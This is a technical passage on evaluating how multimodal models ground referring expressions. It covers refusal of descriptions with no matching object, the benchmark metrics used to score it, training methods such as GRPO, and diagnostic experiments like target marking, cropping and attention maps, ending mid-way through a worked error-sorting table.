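A model whose boxes are right 80% of the time when the object is there should draw a box only if it is at least 56% sure that the object is there. In the standard test the object is always there, so the model doesn't need to make this judgment.

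### Changing one detail

A no-target expression has an empty candidate set because every object in the image lacks at least one property the expression mentions. Test builders usually make one by changing a detail of a true description. *Referring to Any Person* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this for its HumanRef dataset, for example changing "the person wearing a blue hat" to "the person wearing a red hat". It kept a new description only if a second model found no match in the image. The 1,000 no-target expressions in the test set came from a separate round of manual annotation.

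The check is necessary because a changed description can fit another object. On the example desk, "the white mug left of the laptop" becomes a no-target expression if "white" changes to "red", but fits the blue mug if "white" changes to "blue". In *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension*, Wu and Zhang (2026) change colours, directions and names in their OpenRef benchmark, and people then filter out the ambiguous results.

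On POPE's yes/no questions, the correct answer is "no" only if the image contains no object of the named category. A referring expression can fit nothing even when the category is present. For example, "the red mug left of the laptop" has no match in a picture with five mugs if the two left of the laptop aren't red.

A request for a bounding box assumes that the object exists. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes questions that make this assumption about an image from questions about whether an object is present, as in POPE. When the assumption is false, the model has to detect that without being asked. *MMOOC* (2026) further separates questions about something absent, such as what a dog is holding when there is no dog, from questions that give a real object a false attribute, such as what colour a bareheaded man's hat is. Most no-target expressions in REC are of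 the second kind.

Gao and colleagues used the no-target expressions in RefBench-PRO to measure how much the form of the request matters. The model had to draw a box if the object existed in one version, and say whether the object was there in the other.

| Model | Returned no box | Answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.3% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.8% | 64.2% |
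| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 55.1% |

Gao and colleagues describe the yes/no results as close to chance. But if every expression in this version had no target, a model that always answered "no" would score 100%, and the figures would measure only how often each model said "no".

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that the object was absent for 55.1% of the expressions, but it drew a box for all but 3.1%. So for at least 52% of the expressions, it drew a box in one version and in the other answered that the object was absent.

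### Scoring refusals

The usual score is the share of no-target items that the model leaves empty:

refusal rate = no-target items with no box / all no-target items

A program that never draws a box has a refusal rate of 100%, so the refusal rate means little without the accuracy on descriptions that do have a target. VISTAQA's no-target items had the same problem, because a system that readily returned empty masks did well on them.

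Random refusal is a useful baseline. Suppose a model that never refuses has accuracy a on real targets. If it starts refusing a random share r of all requests, it will correctly refuse about r of the false descriptions, but its accuracy on real targets will fall to about a(1 − r). A model has to do better than this to show that it can tell false descriptions from true ones.

The results on HumanRef show why both scores matter. InternVL-2.5-8B refused 54.9% of the no-target expressions and RexSeek, Jiang and colleagues' model, refused 54.1%, but InternVL's average recall on real targets was 29.8%, compared with 85.9% for RexSeek. InternVL's refusals may partly reflect a tendency to return too few boxes.

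For OpenRef, Wu and Zhang propose a graded measure called N3R. They argue that the plain refusal rate treats one hesitant wrong box the same as several confident ones. Their formula gives partial credit for hesitation:

N3R = (1/N) Σᵢ Πₖ (1 − cₖ)

Here N is the number of no-target items, and cₖ is the model's confidence in the k-th box it drew for item i. An item scores 1 if the model draws no boxes, 0.1 if it draws one box with a confidence of 0.9, 0.01 if it draws two such boxes, and 0.7 if it draws one box with a confidence of 0.3.

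The formula penalizes extra boxes, but whether it rewards sensible doubt depends on how the evaluator obtains the confidence. Most multimodal models don't give a confidence for each box, so Wu and Zhang average the probabilities that the model assigned to the coordinate tokens it wrote. These probabilities measure the model's confidence in the coordinates once it has started writing a box, not its confidence that the object exists.

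For "the red mug left of the laptop", a model that splits its probability between the white mug and the blue one would have low coordinate probabilities and get substantial credit. If the blue mug weren't there, the same model might box the white one with high coordinate probabilities and get almost no credit. In both cases it would have failed to detect that no mug is red. The probabilities may also depend on whether a model writes coordinates as digits or as special tokens, which makes comparisons between model families less reliable.

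Wu and Zhang report both measures for five models:

| Model | Refusal rate | N3R |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 73.5% | 75.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 70.6% | 78.7 |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 58.0% | 70.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.8% | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 32.8% | 38.1 |

GLM refused less often than LLaVA but has a higher N3R, because it got about 28% credit on the items where it drew a box, compared with about 6% for LLaVA. Keye refused only 4.1% of expressions that use ordinals but has an N3R of 28.3 on them. A user would have received a wrong box for nearly all of these expressions, so the plain refusal rate is the better main score.

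N3R also has to be considered together with accuracy on real targets. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest N3R of the 14 models in the study, at 90.9, but the second-lowest F1 on real targets, at 34.1%.

### GroundingME

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, combine refusal with other difficult kinds of REC. (This is a different team from the one behind POPE.) The benchmark, which appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, has 1,005 items in four groups:

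- 204 items require the model to distinguish similar objects by their appearance, parts, text or state.
- 300 depend on spatial relations or counting, as with a flag that has five more flags to its right.
- 300 have targets that are very small or partly hidden.
- 201 are no-target items, with a false detail about appearance, parts, text or state.

Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions, and people then corrected them or deliberately added an error. The photographs are large and crowded. Half of the targets with reported sizes fill no more than about 1% of the image, and half of the descriptions are at least 40 words long.

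Li and colleagues tested 25 models from 2025 with reasoning mode turned off where possible, then tested seven of them with it on. The score is Acc@0.5 for real targets and the refusal rate for the no-target group. These are some of the results:

| Model | Similar objects | Spatial | Small or hidden | No target | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.6% | 49.7% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 45.1% |
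| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 65.2% | 73.7% | 45.0% | 5.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.0% | 47.3% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 65.7% | 70.0% | 36.0% | 9.5% | 46.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 59.8% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8% | 34.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 20.7% |

Qwen3-VL-235B had the best overall score without reasoning, at 45.1%. It found 56% of the real targets but never refused. Sixteen of the 25 models never refused, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest refusal rate, at 7.0%.

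The overall score can be misleading because a fifth of the items have no target. A program that always returned nothing would score 20.0%, more than 14 of the 25 models scored. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 because they could not find a coordinate format that gave usable boxes.

People can detect most of the false details. In a check of 100 descriptions, 51 of which matched nothing in the picture, people judged 91% correctly. The published figures are consistent with 45 correct rejections and 3 mistaken ones, although the paper appears to have swapped the labels for precision and recall. People only had to decide whether to reject each description, which may be easier than responding to a request for a box when the request assumes the object exists.

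### When the model notices the mismatch

Reasoning raised the overall score of all seven models that Li and colleagues tested with it. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the improvement came mostly from spatial items, while accuracy fell on similar objects and on small or hidden ones. All seven models refused some no-target items, but none refused more than 9.5% of them.

Two runs of Qwen3-VL-235B on one item suggest why the rate stayed so low. The description is of a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black pants, but the light-haired child in the photograph wears a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. In one run, the model listed these differences and returned nothing. In the other, it noted them too, but reasoned that "the description might have an error" and boxed the child anyway.

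In ordinary conversation, the second response could be sensible. If someone on a beach asks for help finding a child in black pants, a listener who sees a similar child in blue shorts should probably mention that child. But the model returned the box without mentioning the mismatch, and its instructions required every detail to be accurate. Its visual perception was good enough for this item, so better vision would not have corrected the answer.

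Li and colleagues then generated 16 reasoned responses to each item and had a judge model choose the best by comparing them in pairs. The average refusal rate of the 16 responses was 5.7%. When Qwen3-VL-235B judged the responses with their reasoning, the refusal rate rose to 15.9% and the overall score rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that judged without the image, raised the refusal rate to 15.4%, so the written reasoning must often have contained enough evidence to favour a refusal. The selected responses still failed to refuse on about five of every six no-target items.

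### Whether the prompt allowed an empty answer

It is unfair to criticize a model for rarely refusing if its prompt ruled out refusing, as the Qwen prompt in *Point-It-Out* does. Li and colleagues' prompt for GroundingME asks for at most one box and gives an exact format for an empty answer when nothing matches, so the models had clear permission to refuse. However, the prompt first asks for the box of "the object the following statement describes", which suggests that there is one.

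A model's refusal rate can vary widely between tests. Without extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of GroundingME's no-target items, 15.8% of RefBench-PRO's, and 30.5% of a set that Li and colleagues made by altering RefCOCOg descriptions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B also refused none of GroundingME's no-target items. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the FineCops-Ref benchmark, it refused 51.6% of the no-target expressions. On the three parts of gRefCOCO, it refused between 56.5% and 66.4%.

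Differences in prompts may explain some of this variation. Yang and colleagues' training prompt gives the model a full sentence to write if the object doesn't exist, whereas GroundingME requires a null value inside a structured answer. Running the same items with several prompts would show how much the prompt matters.

Description length could matter too. Extra clues make a real target easier to find, but they can also make a false clue easier to miss. If a description has eight clues, one of them false, and a model checks three at random, it has a 3/8 chance of checking the false one. Otherwise it finds an object that fits everything it checked. If a description has two clues, one of them false, a model that checks one at random has a 1/2 chance.

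Wu and Zhang improve refusals without training by comparing a model's responses to two kinds of request, counting the matching objects and drawing boxes around them. If the count differs from the number of boxes, they point out the conflict and ask the model to look again. This raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 32.8% to 90.8% and its F1 on real targets from 54.2% to 56.5%. However, GLM-4.6V refused slightly less often with the check. The model also isn't asked to look again when its count is wrong but matches the number of boxes.

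### Training on false descriptions

Adding no-target expressions to the training data is a more direct remedy. When Jiang and colleagues trained RexSeek without such examples, it never refused on HumanRef, but it refused 54.1% of the time when they included them.

Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B. They took 30,000 true descriptions from RefCOCOg, altered the text to make 30,000 false ones, and trained five versions of the model, each on 30,000 examples with a different mix of true and false. The results below are for GroundingME. The accuracies on real targets combine the published group scores. The last column gives the accuracy the original model would have if it refused at random as often as the trained version.

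| False to true descriptions | Refusal rate | Accuracy on real targets | With random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.0% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| 1 to 8 | 3.5% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
| 1 to 4 | 8.0% | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| 1 to 2 | 11.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 1 to 1 | 16.4% | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 27.9% | 25.5% | 28.0% |

The mixture with the most false descriptions raised the refusal rate from 0% to 27.9% but lowered accuracy on real targets from 38.8% to 25.5%. This meant 56 more correct refusals and 107 fewer correct boxes. The highest accuracy on real targets with any mixture was 33.0%, with a refusal rate of 11.4%.

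None of the five versions did better than random refusal would have. The training may also have made their boxes worse, so this doesn't prove that they refused at random. With the smallest share of false descriptions, the model rarely refused a no-target item, yet accuracy had already fallen by 6 points. RefCOCOg's short descriptions and smaller images may prepare a model poorly for GroundingME. Training a version only on true descriptions would help separate that effect from the effect of learning to refuse.

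On new RefCOCOg images, the same training worked much better. Training on equal numbers of true and false descriptions raised the refusal rate from 30.5% to 94.8%, while accuracy on real targets fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%, a far better result than random refusal would give. The models had learned to recognize false descriptions of the kind they trained on, but little of this carried over to longer descriptions of more crowded scenes.

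The results for RefBench-PRO also suggest that training on similar material can teach a model to refuse descriptions that have no target without making it less accurate on those that do. About a quarter of the expressions in Gao and colleagues' training collection have no target. Their published averages imply that the training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 3.1% to about 58% and improved its accuracy on real targets by about 12 points.

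### Reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues tried to teach refusal with less damage to accuracy on real targets. They started from a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model produces a group of answers to the same request and a program gives each one a reward R. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage A:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

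If a model draws a box in all eight answers to a no-target request, every reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the eight is a refusal with a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each box is about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to refuse.

Their method makes three changes to this procedure:

1. If none of the answers to a no-target request is a refusal, the program forces the model to write one.
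2. When there is a real target, a correct box earns 1, a wrong box 0 and a refusal −1. When there is no target, a refusal earns 1 and a box 0.
3. The program halves the advantages for no-target requests, because refusing is easier to learn than drawing an accurate box.

In a second stage, the model has to explain each refusal. It earns 0.2 for refusing correctly, 0.5 more for mentioning the false detail and 0.3 more for mentioning the true one. Both stages use the same 2,000 examples from FineCops-Ref, half of which have no target.

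The table compares this method with other ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The overall score is for the FineCops-Ref test set, which has three items with a real target for every item without one.

| Training | Accuracy on real targets | Refusal rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
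| Yang and colleagues' method | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% |

The method increased refusals of false descriptions by 56 points and reduced accuracy on real targets by 4 points. Random refusal at the same rate would have reduced accuracy to about 30%, so this is good evidence that the model learned to distinguish false descriptions from true ones.

The ranking of methods by overall score depends on how common no-target requests are, although Yang and colleagues call a higher score strictly better. If s is the share of no-target requests, the overall score is (1 − s) times the accuracy on real targets plus s times the refusal rate. Their method beats ordinary GRPO only when s is below about 40%. With equal numbers of items with and without a target, GRPO would score 68.5% and their method 65.4%.

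The forced refusals seem to matter less than the explanation of the method suggests. Leaving them out of the first stage lowered accuracy on real targets from 69.0% to 68.0% and the refusal rate from 59.5% to 58.4%. Ordinary GRPO also reached a refusal rate of 80.0% without them, so the model must have produced enough refusals on its own to learn from. Leaving out the third change had a larger effect. It lowered accuracy on real targets to 60.9% but raised the refusal rate to 74.5%, so that change largely shifts the balance between the two scores.

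The refusals learned with Yang and colleagues' method carried over to other data better than those in the GroundingME experiment. On gRefCOCO's validation set, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 6.4% to 71.5%. The version that imitated correct answers refused only 12.8% of no-target expressions on gRefCOCO, despite its 95.4% on FineCops-Ref. Yang and colleagues' method hardly changed accuracy on POPE (83.6% before training and 83.7% after), so a yes/no test of object presence would not have shown the improvement.

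The effect of training on accuracy for real targets also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-VL-4B already refused 58.3% of the no-target items in FineCops-Ref. Training raised this to 71.3%, and judging by the overall scores, accuracy on real targets rose by about a point. For MiniCPM-V-4.6, training raised the refusal rate from 1.0% to 53.8%, but accuracy on real targets fell from 61.8% to 52.8%.

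## Working out why a box is wrong

Suppose a model receives the expression "the white mug left of the laptop" and draws a box around a blue mug, which scores zero. The model may have ignored the word "white", mistaken blue for white, or failed to detect the white mug. A box on empty desk also scores zero, but in that case the model may have picked the right mug and written the wrong coordinates.

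An evaluator can separate these causes by making one part of the task easier at a time and measuring how much accuracy improves:

1. Reread the reply on other coordinate scales and with the axes swapped, to catch format errors.
2. Number the objects and ask for a number, so that the model doesn't have to write coordinates.
3. Mark the target and ask about its properties, so that the model doesn't have to find it.
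4. Enlarge the target, so that its details are easier to see.
5. If the expression depends on outside knowledge, ask separately who or what it refers to.

Most of these changes make more than one thing easier, so a large improvement doesn't always have a single explanation.

### Choosing a box instead of drawing one

In set-of-mark prompting, a program draws a numbered mark on each object, and the model answers with the number of the object the expression describes. Ref-Adv (2026) tested GPT-4o this way. A variant shows the model one marked object at a time, and the model answers whether the expression fits it.

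In *Zero-Shot Referring Expression Comprehension via Vision-Language True/False Verification*, Liu and Hu (2025) compared both methods with ordinary box output. Their true-or-false procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the expression and names the kind of object it describes.
2. YOLO-World, a detector trained without COCO images, draws a box around each object of that kind.
3. GPT-5 sees the photograph with one of these boxes at a time and answers true or false.
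4. If exactly one box gets "true", that box is the answer. If several do, GPT-5 chooses among them by number. If none does, it chooses among all the boxes or answers that nothing fits.

These are the Acc@0.5 scores on the validation sets:

| How GPT-5 answered | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote coordinates | 11.7% | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Chose a numbered box | 70.1% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
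| True or false for each box | 79.3% | 74.2% | 72.4% |

Choosing a numbered box raised accuracy by 57 to 58 points, so GPT-5 must have understood many of the expressions for which it wrote a wrong box. But the detector also contributed to the gain, because it supplies boxes that fit well and removes everything of the wrong kind. On RefCOCOg, a random choice among objects of the right category would succeed roughly 38% of the time if the detector found them all. When choosing a numbered box on that dataset, LLaVA, a much weaker model, scored 44.4%, not far above this chance level, while GPT-5 scored 69.7%.

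The first row of the table may also understate GPT-5's ability. GPT-5 did better on RefBench-PRO, which has harder expressions and stricter scoring. A problem with the prompt or the coordinate format could explain the difference, and Liu and Hu do not report checking for such a problem.

The detector can also cause errors, because GPT-5 can't choose an acceptable box if YOLO-World doesn't draw one around the target. The 79.3% score on RefCOCO means that at least that share of items had an acceptable box, but the other 20.7% could include failures of either system. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of failure by counting the items on which no proposed box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the target. If there are 10 such items in 100 and the model gets 79 right, its accuracy on the 90 it could have got right is 79/90, or 88%.

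Liu and Hu explain the advantage of true-or-false questions with a simple case of one target and one distractor. Let p be the probability that the model picks the target when it sees both, q₁ the probability that it answers "true" for the target, and q₂ the probability that it answers "true" for the distractor. If the two answers are independent, and the model falls back on choosing when they are the same, then

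accuracy = q₁(1 − q₂) + p[q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)]

With p = 0.7, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.3, accuracy is 78%, 8 points better than choosing directly. If the model answers "true" just as often for the distractor (q₂ = 0.7), accuracy falls to 62%. The method therefore helps only if the model can reject wrong objects. Extra attempts alone made little difference in the experiment. A majority vote over three numbered choices raised GPT-5's RefCOCO score only from 70.1% to 71.7%.

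For diagnosis, the separate answers are more useful than the final choice, because they can show which word the model failed to apply. For "the white mug left of the laptop", the patterns would be:

| Mugs that get "true" | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Only the target | Writing the coordinates |
| Both mugs on the left | Applying "white" |
| All four white mugs | Applying "left of the laptop" |
| None | Seeing the target or recognizing that it fits |

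Drawing boxes on the image seems to help little if the model still has to write coordinates. When Pang and Oh took the boxes from NVILA-8B's own list of objects and drew them on the photograph, the model's Acc@0.5 on RefCOCO fell by about 2 points. Some of those boxes may have been inaccurate or missed the target, though.

A second comparison comes from MIMO-Bench, a test built on very crowded images and introduced in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026). Six open models chose the target from four marked boxes 53% to 59% of the time. When they had to write coordinates, they succeeded 8% to 25% of the time. A prediction counted as correct if it overlapped the target more than it overlapped any other annotated object, so imprecise box edges can't explain the low scores.

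However, the marks also reduced the number of options. Random choice would succeed 25% of the time with four boxes, but only about 9% among all the annotated objects in an image. After correcting for chance, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 46% with marks and 18% with coordinates. Even this gap may not come from having to write coordinates, since a model that uses half of an expression can often rule out three wrong objects but not thirteen. A fairer comparison would number every object in the image.

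Models also made many errors in CandVG, where they were given candidate boxes and had to select several objects. If a model still chooses wrongly from a full set of accurate boxes, its main problem is not drawing boxes.

### Marking the target

MIMO-Bench also tests whether models can describe an object when they don't have to find it first. It has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about an object's properties, such as colour or pattern, and 400 counting questions. The team took photographs from SA-1B, a large segmentation dataset, and generated other images with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People wrote or checked the expressions and answers.

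Each question identifies its object with an expression, which can be long. One refers to "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white". Another begins with the woman second closest to a person who is described by their distance from someone else. The team counted an average of 9.6 objects, properties and relations per expression for a model to resolve.

On average, a target shares its image with 47.7 other objects of the same category. The segmentation model SAM3 counted these, so the figure includes objects that nobody would confuse with the target, as well as some detection errors. It measures how crowded the images are and isn't comparable with the much lower distractor count for Ref-Adv (2026).

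People answered 89.3% of the property questions correctly on real photographs. The best model, GPT-5 with medium reasoning, answered 52.8%. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would score 34.3%.

On a subset of 800 questions, Mundra and colleagues replaced the expression with a box or outline drawn on the target. The mugs offer a simple parallel. Instead of asking what pattern is on the white mug left of the laptop, the evaluator marks the mug and asks what pattern is on it. In a separate test, the team kept the expression but turned the image grey outside a square window centred on the target. These are results for five of the models:

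| Model | Original question | Target marked | Grey outside a 512-pixel window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.2% | 64.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 46.2% | 64.7% | 61.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 36.1% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39.2% | 45.2% | 47.1% |

Marking the target raised accuracy for all 11 models tested this way, by 6.0 to 25.5 points and 15.5 on average. The gain was larger for more complex expressions, as one would expect if the mark saves the model from resolving them. Even with the target marked, no model answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly.

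Because the object was marked rather than described, the remaining errors can't come from misreading an expression. They may come from misjudging the property, confusing the marked object with its neighbours, or misunderstanding the mark. Across the benchmark, models were wrong about a pillow's type 26% of the time and about its colour 78% of the time. A model that misjudges colour would also struggle to find "the purple pillow" in REC, even if it understood every word.

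Turning the surroundings grey improved accuracy for all 12 models in that experiment, and a 512-pixel window helped more than a 1,024-pixel one. Removing distractors may explain the improvement, but the window is also centred on the target, so it shows the model roughly where to look. Masking the surroundings can also remove context.

To test for these effects, the team tried two other changes on five of the models. The first blurred the surroundings. The second used an image generator to erase objects of the target's category outside the window and fill in the gaps, leaving everything else unchanged. With the smaller window, accuracy rose by an average of 11.1 points for grey, 8.7 for blur and 7.9 for erasing.

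Erasing objects comes closest of the three to testing distractors alone, and its effect varied greatly between models. InternVL3-14B gained 18.4 points, slightly more than it gained from the grey surroundings. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16.9 points from the grey surroundings but nothing from erasing. It also had the largest gain from marking. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be finding the object the expression describes, and the grey surroundings probably helped by pointing to the target. InternVL3-14B seems more easily confused by similar objects.

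The gains from marking and erasing overlap, so adding them together would count some of them twice. If only one plant is left in an image, a model can find it without resolving the rest of the description.

In an ordinary REC test, an evaluator can mark the target and ask about each clue separately. If the model reports that the marked mug is white and left of the laptop but still chooses the blue mug, it can perceive both properties but has failed to combine them or use them to choose.

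### Enlarging the target

A model may also fail because the target is too small to make out. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested this in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) with questions about text in photographs. They gave each model the original photograph and an enlarged crop around the correct answer.

| Model | Small text | Small text, with crop | Large text | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
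| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The crop helped much more when the text was small (less than 0.5% of the image's area) than when it was large (at least 5%). The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can process larger images.

Higher accuracy on an enlarged crop of the target supports the view that size causes errors, but the crop also shows the model where the answer is. Marking the target without enlarging it separates the two effects. Suppose accuracy is 40% on the original image and 70% with the crop. If the mark alone raises accuracy only to 45%, the larger problem is probably seeing the detail. If the mark raises it to 68%, the larger problem is probably finding the object.

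Crops can remove information that the expression needs. A tight crop around the white mug leaves out the laptop, so the model can't use "left of the laptop" to identify the mug. When Pang and Oh cropped images around NVILA-8B's first prediction and asked again, Acc@0.5 on RefCOCO fell by about 14 points, while Acc@0.9 rose by about 7. The model drew tighter boxes on some items but lost the object on others. Some first predictions may also have been in the wrong place, so the crop excluded the target.

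In one version of their test, Mundra and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing crops that contained every object the expression mentions. With 512-pixel crops, the average accuracy of 13 models rose from 39.5% to 48.9%. This is still far below human accuracy, so small object size and crowding outside the crop can't account for most of the difficulty.

In another test, each model gave the coordinates of the region it needed, then answered from an enlarged crop of that region. Accuracy rose for all seven models, by 0.9 to 16.9 points. Repeating the question with the full image raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, so a second try doesn't explain most of the larger gains. The choice of region seems to matter, because accuracy was 48.6% when the crop matched the target closely and 38.6% when it had an IoU below 0.25. Easier objects could account for part of that difference.

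### Knowing who someone is and finding them

Some expressions require facts that are not in the picture. To box "the 2022 Nobel laureate in Physics" in a group photograph, a model has to work out who that is and then find the person. *KnowDR-REC* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,042 expressions of this kind. The photographs come from Wikipedia, and each contains at least four people.

The model reasons in text before it draws a box, which allows the evaluator to score the two parts separately. Let N mean that the model identifies the right person in its text, and B that its box has an IoU above 0.5 with that person. The test reports four measures:

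- the share of items with the right name, P(N)
- the share with the right box, P(B)
- box accuracy when the name is right, P(B | N)
- box accuracy when the name is wrong, P(B | not N)

These results come from the 2025 version of *KnowDR-REC*, which covers 16 models:

| Model | Right name | Right box | Right box when the name is right | Right box when the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 9.4% |
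| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 44.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 61.4% | 72.2% | 80.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6% | 60.6% | 86.4% | 46.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely lacked the knowledge needed to work out who the expression meant, so this can explain few of its wrong boxes. It may have failed to recognize the person in the photograph, or recognized them but given the wrong coordinates. Trouble with coordinates is plausible because the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got twice as many boxes right. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose from numbered people instead of giving coordinates would help to show which explanation is right.

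*KARL* (2025) takes a similar approach with different questions. It turns each grounding item into a multiple-choice question about what the object is, and reports that models often answer correctly but fail to box the object.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the opposite pattern. It named the wrong person on nearly two thirds of the items, yet drew the right box on 46.9% of those. A random choice among four or more people would be right at most a quarter of the time. Jin and colleagues suspect that the model relies on memorized links between images and targets. It could also have picked the most prominent person, who is often the subject of a Wikipedia photograph, or recognized the right person without producing the right name.

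The benchmark also tests models with false descriptions, in which the team changed one fact, such as a person, a relation or a date, so that the expression no longer fitted anyone in the photograph. When Qwen-VL-Plus still drew a box for a false description, it drew it around the original person 59.6% of the time. Its accuracy on true descriptions was 64.6%.

Jin and colleagues treat the choice of the original person as a sign that the model pays too little attention to the text. It is strong evidence that changing the fact often made no difference to the box. But the rest of the description may still fit the original person, so the choice doesn't prove that the model had memorized the photograph.

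### What attention maps can prove

The experiments described so far test how changing the input affects the reply. Attention maps, which VIGOR used to score captions, are often hard to interpret, though they seem to show more directly what a model does with the image.

Some parts of an image receive high attention whatever the question. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues divided the attention for each question by the attention for a general request to describe the image. They then compared the total inside the correct box with the average for all boxes of the same size. In most layers of the four models, the correct box received more than the average, and the difference was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

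They conclude that models tend to locate the right region even when they answer incorrectly. The result suggests that many errors occur after the model has given the right region some weight. But if a box covers 0.5% of the image and receives twice the average, about 99% of the corrected attention is still elsewhere. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show that a model found the right region on any particular question.

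In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models and tested whether the maps could improve answers. They used about 100 questions with annotated evidence to find the layers whose attention best matched it. For each new question, they darkened the parts of the image that received little attention in those layers and asked the model to answer again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models.

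This experiment is better evidence than an attention map alone, because highlighting the right region improved the answers. The team had technical problems extracting attention from four of the eight models, so it used maps from Qwen2.5-VL for them. Those four models' gains show that highlighting the right region helps, but not that the models had found it themselves. The other four, from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, used their own maps and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. Telling the models to focus on the visual evidence, without highlighting it, changed accuracy by less than a point.

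*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reports a more drastic intervention on models given worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers spread the models' attention evenly over the image, accuracy fell to about what it was without examples, or lower. So the models needed some of their usual attention pattern, but this doesn't show which part produced a given answer.

Another kind of map comes from blurring parts of the image rather than from attention weights. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) searched for the pixels that mattered most to an answer. Blurring those pixels should make the answer much less probable, and restoring only them to a blurred image should make it probable again. They then judged by eye whether the important regions were relevant for 100 questions. Both right and wrong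 answers came with relevant regions in some cases and irrelevant ones in others.

In one of their examples, the map helped to explain why a model answered "yellow" when asked about the colour of a flower. The important pixels were in the flower's centre instead of its petals. In others, the model relied on the right region and still misread it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes the same problem in step-by-step reasoning, where attention falls on the right region but the text gives it the wrong property.

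Maps can also highlight a related object. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) includes cases in which a model asked about one object attends to another that often appears with it. In the desk example, the model might attend to the laptop when asked about a computer mouse.

Most of this research concerns questions, many of them about text. REC adds a further complication because a model choosing between the white mug and the blue one has to process both. High attention on the white mug could therefore mean that the model chose it, compared it with the blue mug, or rejected it. An attention map is most useful for suggesting experiments, such as blurring the region with the most attention to see whether the predicted box moves.

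### Sorting ten wrong boxes

Before running any of these experiments, an evaluator can learn a lot by comparing each wrong box with every object in the image. Suppose ten models are given "the white mug left of the laptop" and all ten fail. The target's box still runs from (400, 600) to (560, 780). The blue mug's box runs from (180, 600) to (340, 780), and the laptop's from (620, 400) to (1000, 800). The white mugs on the right have the same size and vertical position as the target, and their left edges are at x = 1060, 1240 and 1420.

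The sorting follows these rules, in order:

1. If another coordinate scale or axis order brings the IoU with the target to at least 0.5, call it a format error.
2. If the IoU with another object is at least 0.5, call it a wrong object.
3. If the box overlaps the target and a distractor about equally, call it undecided.
4. If it overlaps the target more than any other object, call it a badly drawn box around the right object.
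5. Leave anything else unexplained.

| Box | Predicted coordinates | IoU with target | Highest IoU with a distractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185, 605, 340, 780 | 0 | 0.94 (blue mug) | Wrong object |
| 2 | 1060, 600, 1225, 785 | 0 | 0.94 (white mug on right) | Wrong object |
| 3 | 1240, 590, 1400, 780 | 0 | 0.95 (white mug on right) | Wrong object |
| 4 | 620, 420, 1000, 800 | 0 | 0 | Wrong object (laptop, IoU 0.95) |
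| 5 | 340, 540, 620, 840 | 0.34 | 0 | Right object, box too large |
| 6 | 400, 600, 470, 780 | 0.44 | 0 | Right object, box too small |
| 7 | 180, 600, 560, 780 | 0.42 | 0.42 (blue mug) | Undecided |
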